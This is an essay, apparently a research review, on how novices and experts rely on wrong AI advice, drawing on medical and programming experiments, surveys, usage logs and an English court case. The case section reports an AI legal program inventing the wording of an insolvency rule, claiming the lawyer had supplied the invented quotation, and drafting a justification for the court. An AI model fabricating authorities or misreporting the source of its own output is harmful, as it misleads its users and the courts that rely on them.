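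These puzzles also differ from the questions at issue because anyone can check the answers with simple arithmetic. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The experiment is therefore mostly about people who could have checked the answers but didn't. This may be why people who scored higher on a short intelligence test, and those who enjoy effortful thinking, resisted the wrong answers better. Reflection would not help a reader who doesn't know which enzyme breaks down simvastatin.

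### Losing the option of "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) studied how often people decline to give an answer they cannot check. They ran five experiments with 3,132 participants. The participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could say that they did not know. Some could also see advice from Step 3.5 Flash, a model that answered these questions wrongly almost every time.

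In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. The table shows the share of questions that people declined and the share they got right. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it.

| Experiment | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
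|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, no money at stake | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b, no money at stake | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the groups with no money at stake, people answered an average of 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it. IBM Think reported these figures as if they covered every condition, but accuracy fell less when people had money at stake. The second experiment also measured confidence, which rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100 in the groups with no money at stake.

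People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up a right answer for the model's wrong one. In the third experiment without money at stake, people answered 40% of the questions wrongly without AI and 87% with it. With money at stake, the figures in the table imply that people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while those without it lost about 3 cents.

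Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was nearly always wrong, people who followed it cannot have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool. But the participants did not know the model was unreliable on these questions, and nobody told them which answers were wrong. Most people would expect a chatbot to know about films, usually with good reason. When the researchers tried newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all of them missed the hardest question but were often right on the others. The results show what happens when people's expectations are badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence on whether relying on the chatbot was foolish.

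In his interview with IBM Think, Capraro contrasted the results with human advice, where people tend to move only part of the way towards an adviser's opinion. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a person guessing someone's weight can move a third of the way towards another estimate, but a person deciding whether a turtle is green or red has no sensible middle answer.

The finding about "I don't know" may matter most for professionals. A trainee who tells a patient "I'm not sure, let me ask" prevents harm without needing to know more pharmacology. If a chatbot's answer makes her less likely to say this, it weakens a safeguard that does not depend on expertise. The last experiment suggests this could happen even if she doesn't ask for the answer, because the effect was just as strong when the answer appeared automatically, as AI answers do above many search results.

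### Money and feedback

Marcoccia and colleagues expected that putting money at stake would make people say "I don't know" more often, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign in any of the three experiments that AI access weakened it. Money made people consult the AI slightly less, from 5.27 to 4.53 times out of six in the third experiment, and raised the share of right answers among people with AI access. But these people still declined to answer far fewer questions than people without AI.

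Shaw and Nave got a larger change in their third experiment by combining money with feedback. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group overruled 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed slightly more of its right ones. Because everyone in the group got both the money and the feedback, the experiment cannot separate their effects. The feedback may well have mattered more, because people could learn from it that the chatbot was often wrong, which they could not learn from the money alone.

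Some of these results can be compared using the ratio from the calculation of false trust, which is the share of wrong answers people accepted divided by the share of right answers they accepted. At a ratio of 1, people accept wrong answers as often as right ones, so their scrutiny does not reduce the odds of error. The Shaw and Nave figures cover only the puzzles on which people consulted the chatbot, and the figures from Shekar and colleagues count "low-accuracy" answers as wrong.

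| Experiment | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palod and colleagues, answer only | 60% | 54% | 0.90 |
| Palod and colleagues, post-hoc explanation | 74% | 58% | 0.78 |
| Palod and colleagues, two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.69 |
| Shekar and colleagues, medical answers | 95% | 87% | 0.92 |
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | 93% | 80% | 0.86 |
| Shaw and Nave, second experiment, 30-second limit | 67% | 72% | 1.07 |
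| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, control group | 88% | 80% | 0.91 |
| Shaw and Nave, third experiment, money and feedback | 92% | 58% | 0.63 |

People usually did a little better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The exception was the group with 30 seconds per puzzle, which followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Even in the best result, with money and immediate feedback on puzzles anyone could check, people's scrutiny cut the odds of error by just over a third.

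### How ordinary use differs

All of these models were wrong far more often than a good chatbot is in late 2026. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong, as did Shaw and Nave, and the models in the Steyvers experiments were right on only 50% to 63% of the selected questions. The practical reason is that a high error rate reduces the number of participants needed. Each group of 25 people in the Palod study judged about 100 wrong answers. If only 3% of the model's answers had been wrong, each group would have needed more than 400 people to judge that many. But with such high error rates, these experiments could not show how people judge a chatbot that they have used for months and hardly ever caught in a mistake.

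The models tested are also old or weak by current standards, from GPT-3 to DeepSeek R1 and Step 3.5 Flash. People probably still like long, clear explanations as much as they did then, but the models' errors have changed. These experiments provide no good evidence on how people respond to the rarer mistakes of a model such as GPT-6 Astra.

Participants also had little to lose. Most worked online for a few dollars, and the largest bonus for a single judgment was 25 cents, apart from Shaw and Nave's lottery for $20. A pharmacist who could harm a patient has more reason to be careful. But she may also be tired and have a queue at the counter, and the 30-second limit is closer to her situation than a quiet online task. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

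The experiments also gave people little chance to check the answers. Steyvers and colleagues told participants not to look up the trivia answers, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether anyone searched the web. The results are therefore a poor guide to how the trainee would judge a claim about a drug interaction, which could be looked up in two minutes. They are more relevant to the developer working with an unfamiliar protocol, who may have nowhere to look it up.

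Finally, people could not question the model about its answer, except to a limited extent in Shaw and Nave's experiments. A real user can ask why, object or request an example. This might expose a weak explanation, or it might lead the model to defend that explanation at length. In the Steyvers study, longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at judging the answers.

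## Do novices fare worse than experts? Studies that compare them

A trainee pharmacist has less knowledge to check a wrong explanation against than one with 20 years' practice, so she should be easier to mislead. To test this, researchers have to give novices and experts the same wrong advice and see how often each group accepts it. Few studies do this, and most of those are in medicine. In the older ones, the advice is a verdict on an image, with no explanation.

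### Wrong suggestions about mammograms and brain scans

The best-known comparison is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first 10 of these ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

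| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, beginner, moderately experienced and very experienced radiologists did about equally well. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced radiologists rated more than twice as many mammograms correctly as the beginners, but they still misrated over half. The moderately experienced radiologists did much closer to the beginners than to the very experienced ones. Weisberg's experiment had a somewhat similar result, in that irrelevant statements about the brain swayed neuroscience students about as much as novices. If this holds more widely, a few years in a job protect people less than one might hope.

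Dratsch and colleagues made up both the AI system and its suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the experiment measured how doctors respond to supposed AI advice, not to a working product. The figures also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, not readings with and without AI, so the veterans' lead might partly reflect greater skill on those 12 images.

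*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* is a smaller study that deals with that problem. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI wrongly marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel that can burst. Without AI, all three experience groups rated these scans as unremarkable 60% to 63% of the time. With the false alarms, the share fell to 23% among inexperienced readers and 47% among moderately experienced ones, and did not change among the very experienced. Because the groups performed about equally without AI, greater skill at reading these scans does not explain the gap. But each percentage comes from just 30 readings, and one unusually suggestible beginner could account for much of the difference.

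### Experience and who benefits from AI

A much larger study seems to contradict these results. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) had 140 radiologists estimate the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI, and measured how much closer the AI brought each radiologist's estimates to the truth. Some improved and others got worse, but neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor having used AI tools predicted who would benefit. When they combined all three factors, the radiologists they expected to benefit more gained 0.070 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.091 for the rest.

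The two findings are compatible. Yu and colleagues found that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse, but they compared radiologists by experience only on the overall benefit of AI. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and that its correct advice raises a junior doctor's accuracy by 4 points while its wrong advice lowers it by 30. The average gain is 0.6 points. If correct advice raises a senior doctor's accuracy by 1 point and wrong advice lowers it by 3, the average gain is also 0.6. A study of overall benefit would find no difference between the two doctors, even though wrong advice lowers the junior doctor's accuracy ten times as much.

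Yu and colleagues also explain why studies so often find that the weakest participants gain most from AI. A radiologist who has a bad run of cases without AI looks weak, and then seems to improve with it simply because the bad luck has ended. When they measured skill and benefit on the same cases, weaker radiologists appeared to gain more. When they used separate cases for each, the link between skill and benefit was no longer statistically significant.

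In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 second-year medical students ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26, and those who started out weakest gained most. But students at the bottom of the scale could only move up, and one case is a poor measure of a student's ability. The study also included no experienced doctors for comparison.

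### Laypeople, students and doctors with written explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) is the closest test of written explanations. An image classifier made diagnoses from photographs of skin. Some participants saw only its diagnosis and confidence, while others also read an explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. Two further groups saw heat maps or similar photographs instead of the written explanation.

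In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each person saw 12 photographs, 10 of which the AI classified correctly. The table shows how much the AI changed their accuracy.

| What people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Verdict with GPT-4V's explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

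The explanation made people follow the AI more, whether the AI was right or wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the average gain was still larger with the explanation (7.7 points) than with the verdict alone (4.8 points). The explanation added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong, so by these figures it would help laypeople on average if the AI were right more than about 58% of the time. That calculation treats a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm, although it is worse for the patient.

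In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had to name the disease in a photograph, a much harder task. Wrong AI diagnoses barely changed their accuracy, with or without an explanation, and Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise made the doctors resilient. In an MIT News report on the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe likewise writes that incorrect AI advice did not mislead clinicians.

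This conclusion is too strong. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was the right disease in only 11.5% of cases, so they had little accuracy to lose. A doctor who drops her own wrong diagnosis for the AI's wrong one gets the same score as before, and so counts as resilient. The laypeople were right about 70% of the time by themselves, so their accuracy could drop much more.

Because the two tasks differed, Xu and colleagues also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they were right only in cases where the AI was right, and estimated that the share of deferential participants was 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. This comparison is fairer, but the label is flawed because it can also fit people who ignore the AI. Someone who ignores it and is right 11.5% of the time would get both of two cases wrong about 78%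 of the time, and would count as deferential if those were the cases where the AI erred. The students may have followed the AI more, or they may have known less about skin disease. The same flaw weakens the finding that deferential people had performed worse before they saw the AI's advice.

Another of the study's results does not have this flaw, because it compares doctors with doctors. Half of them saw the AI's diagnosis before making their own. Among doctors who read GPT-4V's explanations, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 percentage points higher in the group that saw its diagnosis first. The study assigned doctors to groups at random, so their knowledge should not have differed much between groups. But with 153 doctors in eight groups, a difference of 19 points is only about four people.

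In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from his own department, Columbia DBMI, Xu suggests that experience might matter because an expert can test an explanation against what they already know, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. In the pharmacist example, a colleague who remembers that clarithromycin blocks a liver enzyme will notice if the chatbot claims the opposite, but the trainee may be learning about the enzyme from the chatbot itself. The experiment's results are consistent with this account, though the researchers did not observe how either group used the explanations.

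### Doctors who should have known better

Qualified doctors can also become less accurate when a chatbot is wrong, even after training in how to use one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary medical resources. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

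Doctors offered ChatGPT advice with errors in three of six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors offered error-free advice. The gap was 14.0 points after statistical adjustment. The first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases in the group offered flawed advice, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the three sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the whole gap in reasoning scores came from the three cases with errors, where it would have averaged about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the loss was probably larger among those who read the wrong advice.

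The trial is good evidence that competent people follow wrong advice, but we can learn little from it about inexperience, because its main results are averages for each group of 22 doctors and do not separate junior from senior ones. It also cannot show whether the course helped, because everyone had taken it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 trained doctors, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1 but tested a remedy rather than the effect of experience.

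In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 doctors who worked in dermatology, 20 of whom had practised for at least ten years since finishing their specialist training. The doctors answered multiple-choice questions in their field, then saw an answer from a system built on Llama-4 Scout, an openly available model, together with passages from textbooks and clinical guidelines. They judged whether each passage supported the system's answer, and could then change their own answer.

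The system helped doctors at every level of experience, and average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases, however, a doctor had been right and the system was wrong. Doctors who saw no support for the system's answer in the passages kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a passage supported it kept their own in only 8 of 23. A passage about the right disease or drug can easily seem to establish a wrong answer.

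These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not report them separately for junior and senior doctors. It is also unclear whether seeing support in the passage made doctors doubt their answers, or whether doctors who were already beginning to doubt were readier to see support. Still, the doctors were reading about their own specialty with the source text in front of them, so they had about as good a chance to catch an error as any professional gets. A trainee pharmacist who opens a cited source could make the same mistake more easily.

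### Programmers and consultants

Outside medicine, the studies that people most often cite as evidence of a novice penalty were not designed to measure one. Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave people security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. But the main comparison is between people with and without AI, so it does not show whether beginners did worse than experienced programmers.

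The size of the effect is also uncertain. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) contrasts this result with an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues, in which programmers with AI suggestions wrote C code with only about 10% more security bugs than a control group did. Both experiments used assistants that are now several generations old.

Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues (2023), in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, examined ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. Readers missed errors in some answers and sometimes preferred ChatGPT's wrong answer to a person's right one. The study mainly assessed the quality of the answers, so any conclusion about beginners is again an inference. It seems a reasonable one, since people usually post questions on such a site because they don't know the answer.

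*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with GPT-4 and 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants, who were not beginners. One task was a business case that the researchers had designed to be too hard for the model, because solving it required combining information from a spreadsheet and interviews. According to a summary by Business Data Solutions (2026), 84.5% of the consultants without AI got the right answer, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with AI.

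Most of these consultants could evidently have solved the case by themselves. They are more like the people who got the bat-and-ball puzzle wrong with a chatbot's help than like people who cannot check an explanation. The result shows that skilled professionals do not always use their skill when a model offers an answer. It does not support the idea that novices are worse at this, because the comparison included no novices.

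Other research on programmers has had similar findings. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025) cites work in which both novices and experts had difficulty finding errors in code from language models. *From Prompting to Verification* (2026) reports that developers at all levels of experience recognise the risks of such code but do not consistently check it more carefully, which limits any advantage experienced developers have in knowing what to look for.

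### Knowing how well one is doing

People can ask for help when they know they need it, so it matters whether working with AI distorts their view of their own performance. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser* (Fernandes et al., 2025) found that people who solved problems with AI overestimated how well they had done. Those who knew more about AI judged themselves less accurately. Their familiarity with AI may have given them confidence in results they hadn't checked.

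People do not always overestimate how well they did, however. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people worked with AI in one of several ways or without it, and then estimated how many questions they had got right on a six-question test. Every group underestimated its score on average, by 0.93 questions without AI and 0.53 with ordinary AI access, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. In every group, people's confidence in an answer also predicted whether it was right better than chance would.

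Low confidence can itself make people vulnerable. According to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias, and Mammography Assessment*, the inexperienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment gave the AI system a median score of 9 out of 10 for accuracy and themselves 2 out of 10 for skill. They had just watched the system get ten mammograms out of ten right, and given those beliefs, following it was sensible. If they were mistaken, it was about the system, not themselves, and telling them to be more modest would have made things worse.

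The medical students in Hayden and colleagues' study also apparently could not reliably tell whether the chatbot was helping, although they could tell that it had changed their minds. Students whose accuracy had improved and students whose accuracy had got worse both rated its influence higher than students whose accuracy had not changed.

### Subject knowledge, years in the job and knowledge of AI

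"Experience" covers several things that usually go together. A veteran radiologist knows more about mammograms than a beginner, has worked for longer, and may have used more AI tools. A study that only compares veterans with beginners cannot show which of these differences matters. More years of work also don't always mean more knowledge of a given subject, since a trainee pharmacist who wrote her thesis on a new drug may know more about it than a colleague with 20 years of experience who has never dispensed it.

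*A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* (2026) partly separates the effects of seniority and subject knowledge. It tested how much a language model's support improved doctors' stroke treatment decisions. Among doctors who did not specialise in stroke, the odds of a correct decision rose by a factor of 4.0 for junior doctors and 3.2 for senior ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Expert specialists gained little, probably because they already did well. How much these doctors gained therefore depended more on whether they were specialists than on their seniority. The study measured only the overall benefit, not how doctors responded to wrong recommendations.

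In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, being a student and having less expertise in skin disease were each associated with about the same increase in deference, though on the flawed measure described above. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that junior trainees and non-specialists both agree with wrong AI output more often. It also reports that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. That may partly explain the pattern, since most answers are harder to check for someone who doesn't know the field.

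The evidence that knowing about AI protects people is even weaker. In Yu and colleagues' study, experience with AI tools did not predict who benefited. The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial lost accuracy despite 20 hours of training, though they might have lost more without it. Someone who understands how language models work knows that any answer might be wrong, but she may still not know that clarithromycin blocks the enzyme.

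| Study | Kind of experience | Did it compare more and less experienced people? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Experience as a radiologist | Yes, with wrong advice | Beginners did much worse |
| Yu and colleagues | Years, specialty and use of AI tools | Yes, for overall benefit | No clear difference |
| Xu and colleagues | Medical students or doctors; expertise in skin disease | Yes, on a flawed measure | Students deferred somewhat more |
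| Qazi and colleagues | Training in AI | No, all had the training | Trained doctors lost accuracy |
| Chanda and colleagues | Years since specialist training | Only for overall benefit | All levels gained |
| Perry and colleagues | None in the main comparison | No, a novice penalty is an inference | AI users wrote less secure code |
| Kabir and colleagues | None in the main comparison | No, a novice penalty is an inference | Readers missed some errors |
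| Dell’Acqua and colleagues | None in the main comparison | No, all were consultants | AI users did worse on one task |

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) sorts people into experts and non-experts by how expert they feel, whatever their qualifications. The distinction between felt and actual expertise matters because a confident amateur may resist a model's advice as firmly as a specialist would, with much less reason.

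### How large the novice penalty is

There is fairly good evidence that novices do worse than experts when the AI is wrong and the task is to read a medical image. Two experiments found a large gap between the groups. For written explanations, the evidence comes mainly from Xu and colleagues' study of students, where the difference was small and hard to interpret. For software and consulting, it is a plausible guess that novices do worse. No study here gave novices and experts the same wrong explanation of something like an encryption protocol and counted how many in each group accepted it.

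How much the penalty lowers novices' overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI errs. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong. At that rate, the very experienced radiologists would rate 71.3% of mammograms correctly and the inexperienced 61.7%, and wrong suggestions would account for 7.7 of the 9.5 points between them. If only 3% of the suggestions were wrong and everyone responded to suggestions as before, the figures would be 81.2% and 77.9%, and wrong suggestions would account for only 0.8 points of the gap. That assumption may be too optimistic, because people who almost never see an error may stop looking for errors, though this would apply to experienced radiologists as well.

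Experts also make the opposite mistake of ignoring correct AI advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* cites research in which experienced radiologists were more likely than novices to do this, especially when the advice contradicted their first diagnosis. This mistake does more harm as models improve. Suppose an expert corrects half of a model's wrong answers but also replaces 4% of its right answers with wrong ones. A novice who accepts everything will make fewer mistakes than this expert once the model is right more than about 93% of the time.

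With a model as accurate as the best ones of late 2026, novices could therefore do better than experts on average on routine questions. The model is most likely to be wrong on unusual questions, which a trainee would once have taken to an expert. An expert is more likely than a novice to notice those errors, provided she has formed her own view and doesn't treat a source as proof just because it looks relevant.

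## Evidence from work: surveys, usage records and court cases

Researchers who plant errors in AI advice know which answers are wrong, but they can't learn from this how often professionals act on wrong answers at work. Surveys, records of real conversations and court judgments give better evidence of that, although surveys and judgments include only errors that somebody noticed.

### What workers report

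The largest survey is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026. During one week in December 2025, a version of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, interviewed 80,508 of its users in 159 countries. Claude also sorted the answers into categories. Unreliability was the most common worry, mentioned by 26.7% of people when asked how AI could develop in ways they would not want. This category included invented facts, fake citations and checking that takes so long it defeats the purpose.

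In a second count, which covered remarks made at any point in the interview, 37% of people described unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and about four fifths of them had seen it for themselves. 22% described AI as an aid to decisions. Anthropic compared five benefits with five matching harms, and this was the only pair in which more people mentioned the harm.

Nearly half of the lawyers had encountered unreliable output themselves, yet lawyers also reported the highest rate of actual improvements in their decisions. Both can be true because someone who uses AI for many tasks can benefit from most of them and still find mistakes. Lawyers are also unusually well placed to catch some mistakes, such as made-up cases, which do not appear in the law reports. People in another profession might report fewer errors simply because they notice fewer.

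One researcher told the interviewer about "a large, slow hallucination", a series of consistent, confident answers with subtle errors that built on one another. The researcher eventually discovered the errors, but someone who never did would have had nothing to complain about and might even have counted the experience as a benefit. About 30% of the interviewees said AI had already helped them learn, though nobody tested whether what they had learned was true.

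The interviewees were active Claude users who had found AI useful enough to keep using it, and the interviewer asked about their hopes before their worries. Both probably made the answers more positive. Heavy users also have more chances to run into errors, which has the opposite effect. They had used models from 2025 and earlier, so the share of users who run into errors today may be lower.

People who can spot errors in AI output may still not look for them. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 knowledge workers who used AI at least weekly and collected 936 examples of how they used it in their jobs. According to THE Journal's *Study Finds Generative AI Could Inhibit Critical Thinking* (2025), those with more confidence in the AI tended to think less critically about its output, while those with more confidence in their own skills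 tended to think more critically.

If the survey's findings hold for trainees, they would scrutinise AI output less, since they usually have less confidence in their own skills. But the participants rated their own effort from memory, and they may have trusted the AI most on easy tasks, which needed little thought. The survey also measured confidence, not knowledge.

Other surveys asked more directly about checking AI output. KPMG (2025) reports British results from a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries, which it ran with the University of Melbourne. Of the British workers who used AI, 58% had relied on its output at work without evaluating its accuracy, and 54% had made mistakes because of AI. The first figure includes people who skipped the check once as well as people who never check, so it doesn't mean that 58% of AI output goes unchecked. Desmarais (2025) reports that almost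 half of those who used AI at work did not trust it.

Students, who will soon be junior professionals, give similar answers. *Most students report AI errors but only half often check content* (Times Higher Education, 2026) describes a King's College London survey in which 85% of students who used AI had found problems in its output, but fewer than half of students said they regularly checked it. Finding errors is evidently not enough to make many students check regularly.

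Managers give a very different account. In a Censuswide poll of 1,000 British decision-makers in fields such as finance and healthcare, 99% claimed that their staff regularly checked chatbot output, Quinn reports on the technology site Digit. UnlikelyAI, a company with a commercial interest in more trustworthy AI, commissioned the poll. The managers were describing other people's habits, and few would want to admit that their staff do not check. The figure also covers everything from a quick "sense check" to redoing the task by hand.

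Workers may skip checks because nothing happens when they do. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) cites a March 2026 paper which found that service workers failed to validate AI output mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. This resembles Shaw and Nave's experiment, in which people overruled more wrong answers when they got money and immediate feedback. Professionals get no immediate feedback when their wrong advice comes to light two years later, or never.

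### Records of actual use

Unlike survey answers, conversation logs do not depend on people's memory or honesty. The *AI Fluency Index* (Anthropic, 2026) used Claude to classify 9,830 multi-turn conversations from one week in January 2026 by whether the user showed behaviours such as clarifying a goal, checking a fact or questioning the model's reasoning.

In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one and moving on. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in these conversations as in the rest. Even if they had questioned it in every one of these conversations, the share for the rest would be only about 18%, and the true figure was probably well below that.

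Users were also less critical in the 1,209 conversations where Claude produced something that looked finished, such as a document, an app or a piece of code. They specified what they wanted more often than users in the other conversations did; for example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask Claude to explain its reasoning (3.1 points).

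People may be more willing to accept a document because it is polished, as the research on fluency would predict. Or they may have tested the app or shown the document to a colleague, which a log of the conversation would not show. A trainee pharmacist who reads a chatbot's answer and then looks up both drugs in a reference work leaves the same log as one who believes the answer straight away.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because the index counts asking a chatbot to explain its reasoning as a sign of skill. The request only produces more text from the same source, and a user can repeat it many times without ever checking the answer, as a junior solicitor in London did two months later.

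### A rule that did not exist

In March 2026 an insolvency practitioner (a specialist who takes charge of failed companies) was moving to a new firm, and the practitioners taking over some of his cases applied to the High Court for a transfer. Their solicitors, Pinsent Masons, also asked the court to release him from liability for his past work on the cases. *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (Mullen, 2026), the judge's account of what followed, draws on 59 pages of chat between a recently qualified solicitor, referred to as Lawyer A, and an AI program that the law firm was piloting.

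The law lets a court release an administrator, but the judge had asked what power it had to release a liquidator. Lawyer A put this question to the program on 20 March. The program first suggested rule 12.39 of the insolvency rules, which is about inspecting court files, on the grounds that it would be anomalous if a court could transfer cases but not release the outgoing liquidator. Lawyer A then asked about rule 12.37, the one they had applied under, and the program replied that rule 12.37(5) expressly allowed the release.

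Rule 12.37(5) actually deals with who may apply when one of the outgoing office-holders is an administrator. When Lawyer A asked for the rule's exact wording, the program produced a sentence in the style of real legislation, with two lettered sub-paragraphs. The first was "the release of the outgoing officeholder". The program added that it was not fully confident of the wording and that Lawyer A should check it on the government's legislation website before relying on it.

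Lawyer A emailed the text to a senior associate without mentioning the AI. The associate had once looked for such a power and found none, so she assumed Lawyer A had found something she had missed. On 30 March the program drafted a letter to the court that quoted the invented rule as its authority. A partner approved the letter at 1.10pm, accepting the quotation as genuine. The senior associate looked at it only briefly, because the partner had already checked it, and approved it at 2.10pm.

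Lawyer A seems to have had doubts. At 2.27pm they asked the program again for the exact wording, got the same text with another warning, and asked it to search for the rule, which it could not do. They then asked where the quotation came from. The program answered that Lawyer A had supplied it, although the program had invented it ten days earlier. Lawyer A said the quotation was more of a paraphrase, and the program strongly recommended spending a few minutes looking up the real text. Lawyer A removed the quotation marks, left in the words "which provides as follows", and sent the letter at 2.51pm.

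The judge looked up the rule, could not find the text anywhere in the insolvency rules, and asked for an explanation. Lawyer A went back to the program, which now attributed the wording to rule 12.37(8). This was also wrong. Lawyer A then pasted in the whole rule, and only then did the program's output state that the wording did not exist and that the honest course was to admit this. Lawyer A instead asked it to include a reason why the letter had referred to the rule, and the program generated one.

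The senior associate, who believed that Lawyer A had done some real research, wrote that the letter should present the text as a summary drawn from "X Y and Z". Lawyer A pasted the associate's message into the chat, and the program generated suggestions for what X, Y and Z might be. It also warned that the explanation had to match how the wording had really come about. The second letter described the text to the court as a summary conclusion from several provisions, but this explanation was devised afterwards, and nobody had reached the statement by reasoning.

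Mullen accepted that the senior associate and the partner had not meant to mislead the court, but found that they had apparently failed to supervise Lawyer A adequately. Either of them should have checked the text. They should also have told Lawyer A to check every reference from the AI, and to say when research came from it and whether anyone had checked it. An earlier English ruling had established that lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty to check it.

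The judge found Lawyer A's conduct "very troubling" and considered contempt proceedings, but thought them disproportionate given the limited harm and Lawyer A's inexperience. The findings were also not final, because the judge had no evidence from Lawyer A. The judgment served as a public rebuke to the firm and the two senior lawyers, and the firm had already reported itself to the solicitors' regulator. The clients got the substance of the order they wanted after some delay, and the firm agreed to pay their extra costs.

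The junior's inexperience alone does not explain the mistake, because a partner with more than 25 years in the profession passed the same text. The senior associate had relevant knowledge but set it aside when she saw what looked like a quotation. Neither the partner nor the senior associate knew the text came from a chatbot. They trusted the junior, who trusted the program, and the senior associate also trusted the partner's review. All three lawyers accepted the text without any evidence beyond the program's reply.

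All three could have checked the rule within minutes, and the case is mostly about their failure to do so. The legal question behind it is harder. The second letter relied on rule 12.37(1)(e), a real rule that lets an application ask for any other order that is "necessary or expedient". The judge doubted that this creates a power to release a liquidator, but noted that views seem to differ and left the question undecided. If the program had offered only this argument in March, with an accurate quotation, Lawyer A could not have refuted it by looking up the text. The court might have rejected the argument, but it is very unlikely to have called a hearing about the lawyers' conduct.

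### Whether juniors cause more of these cases

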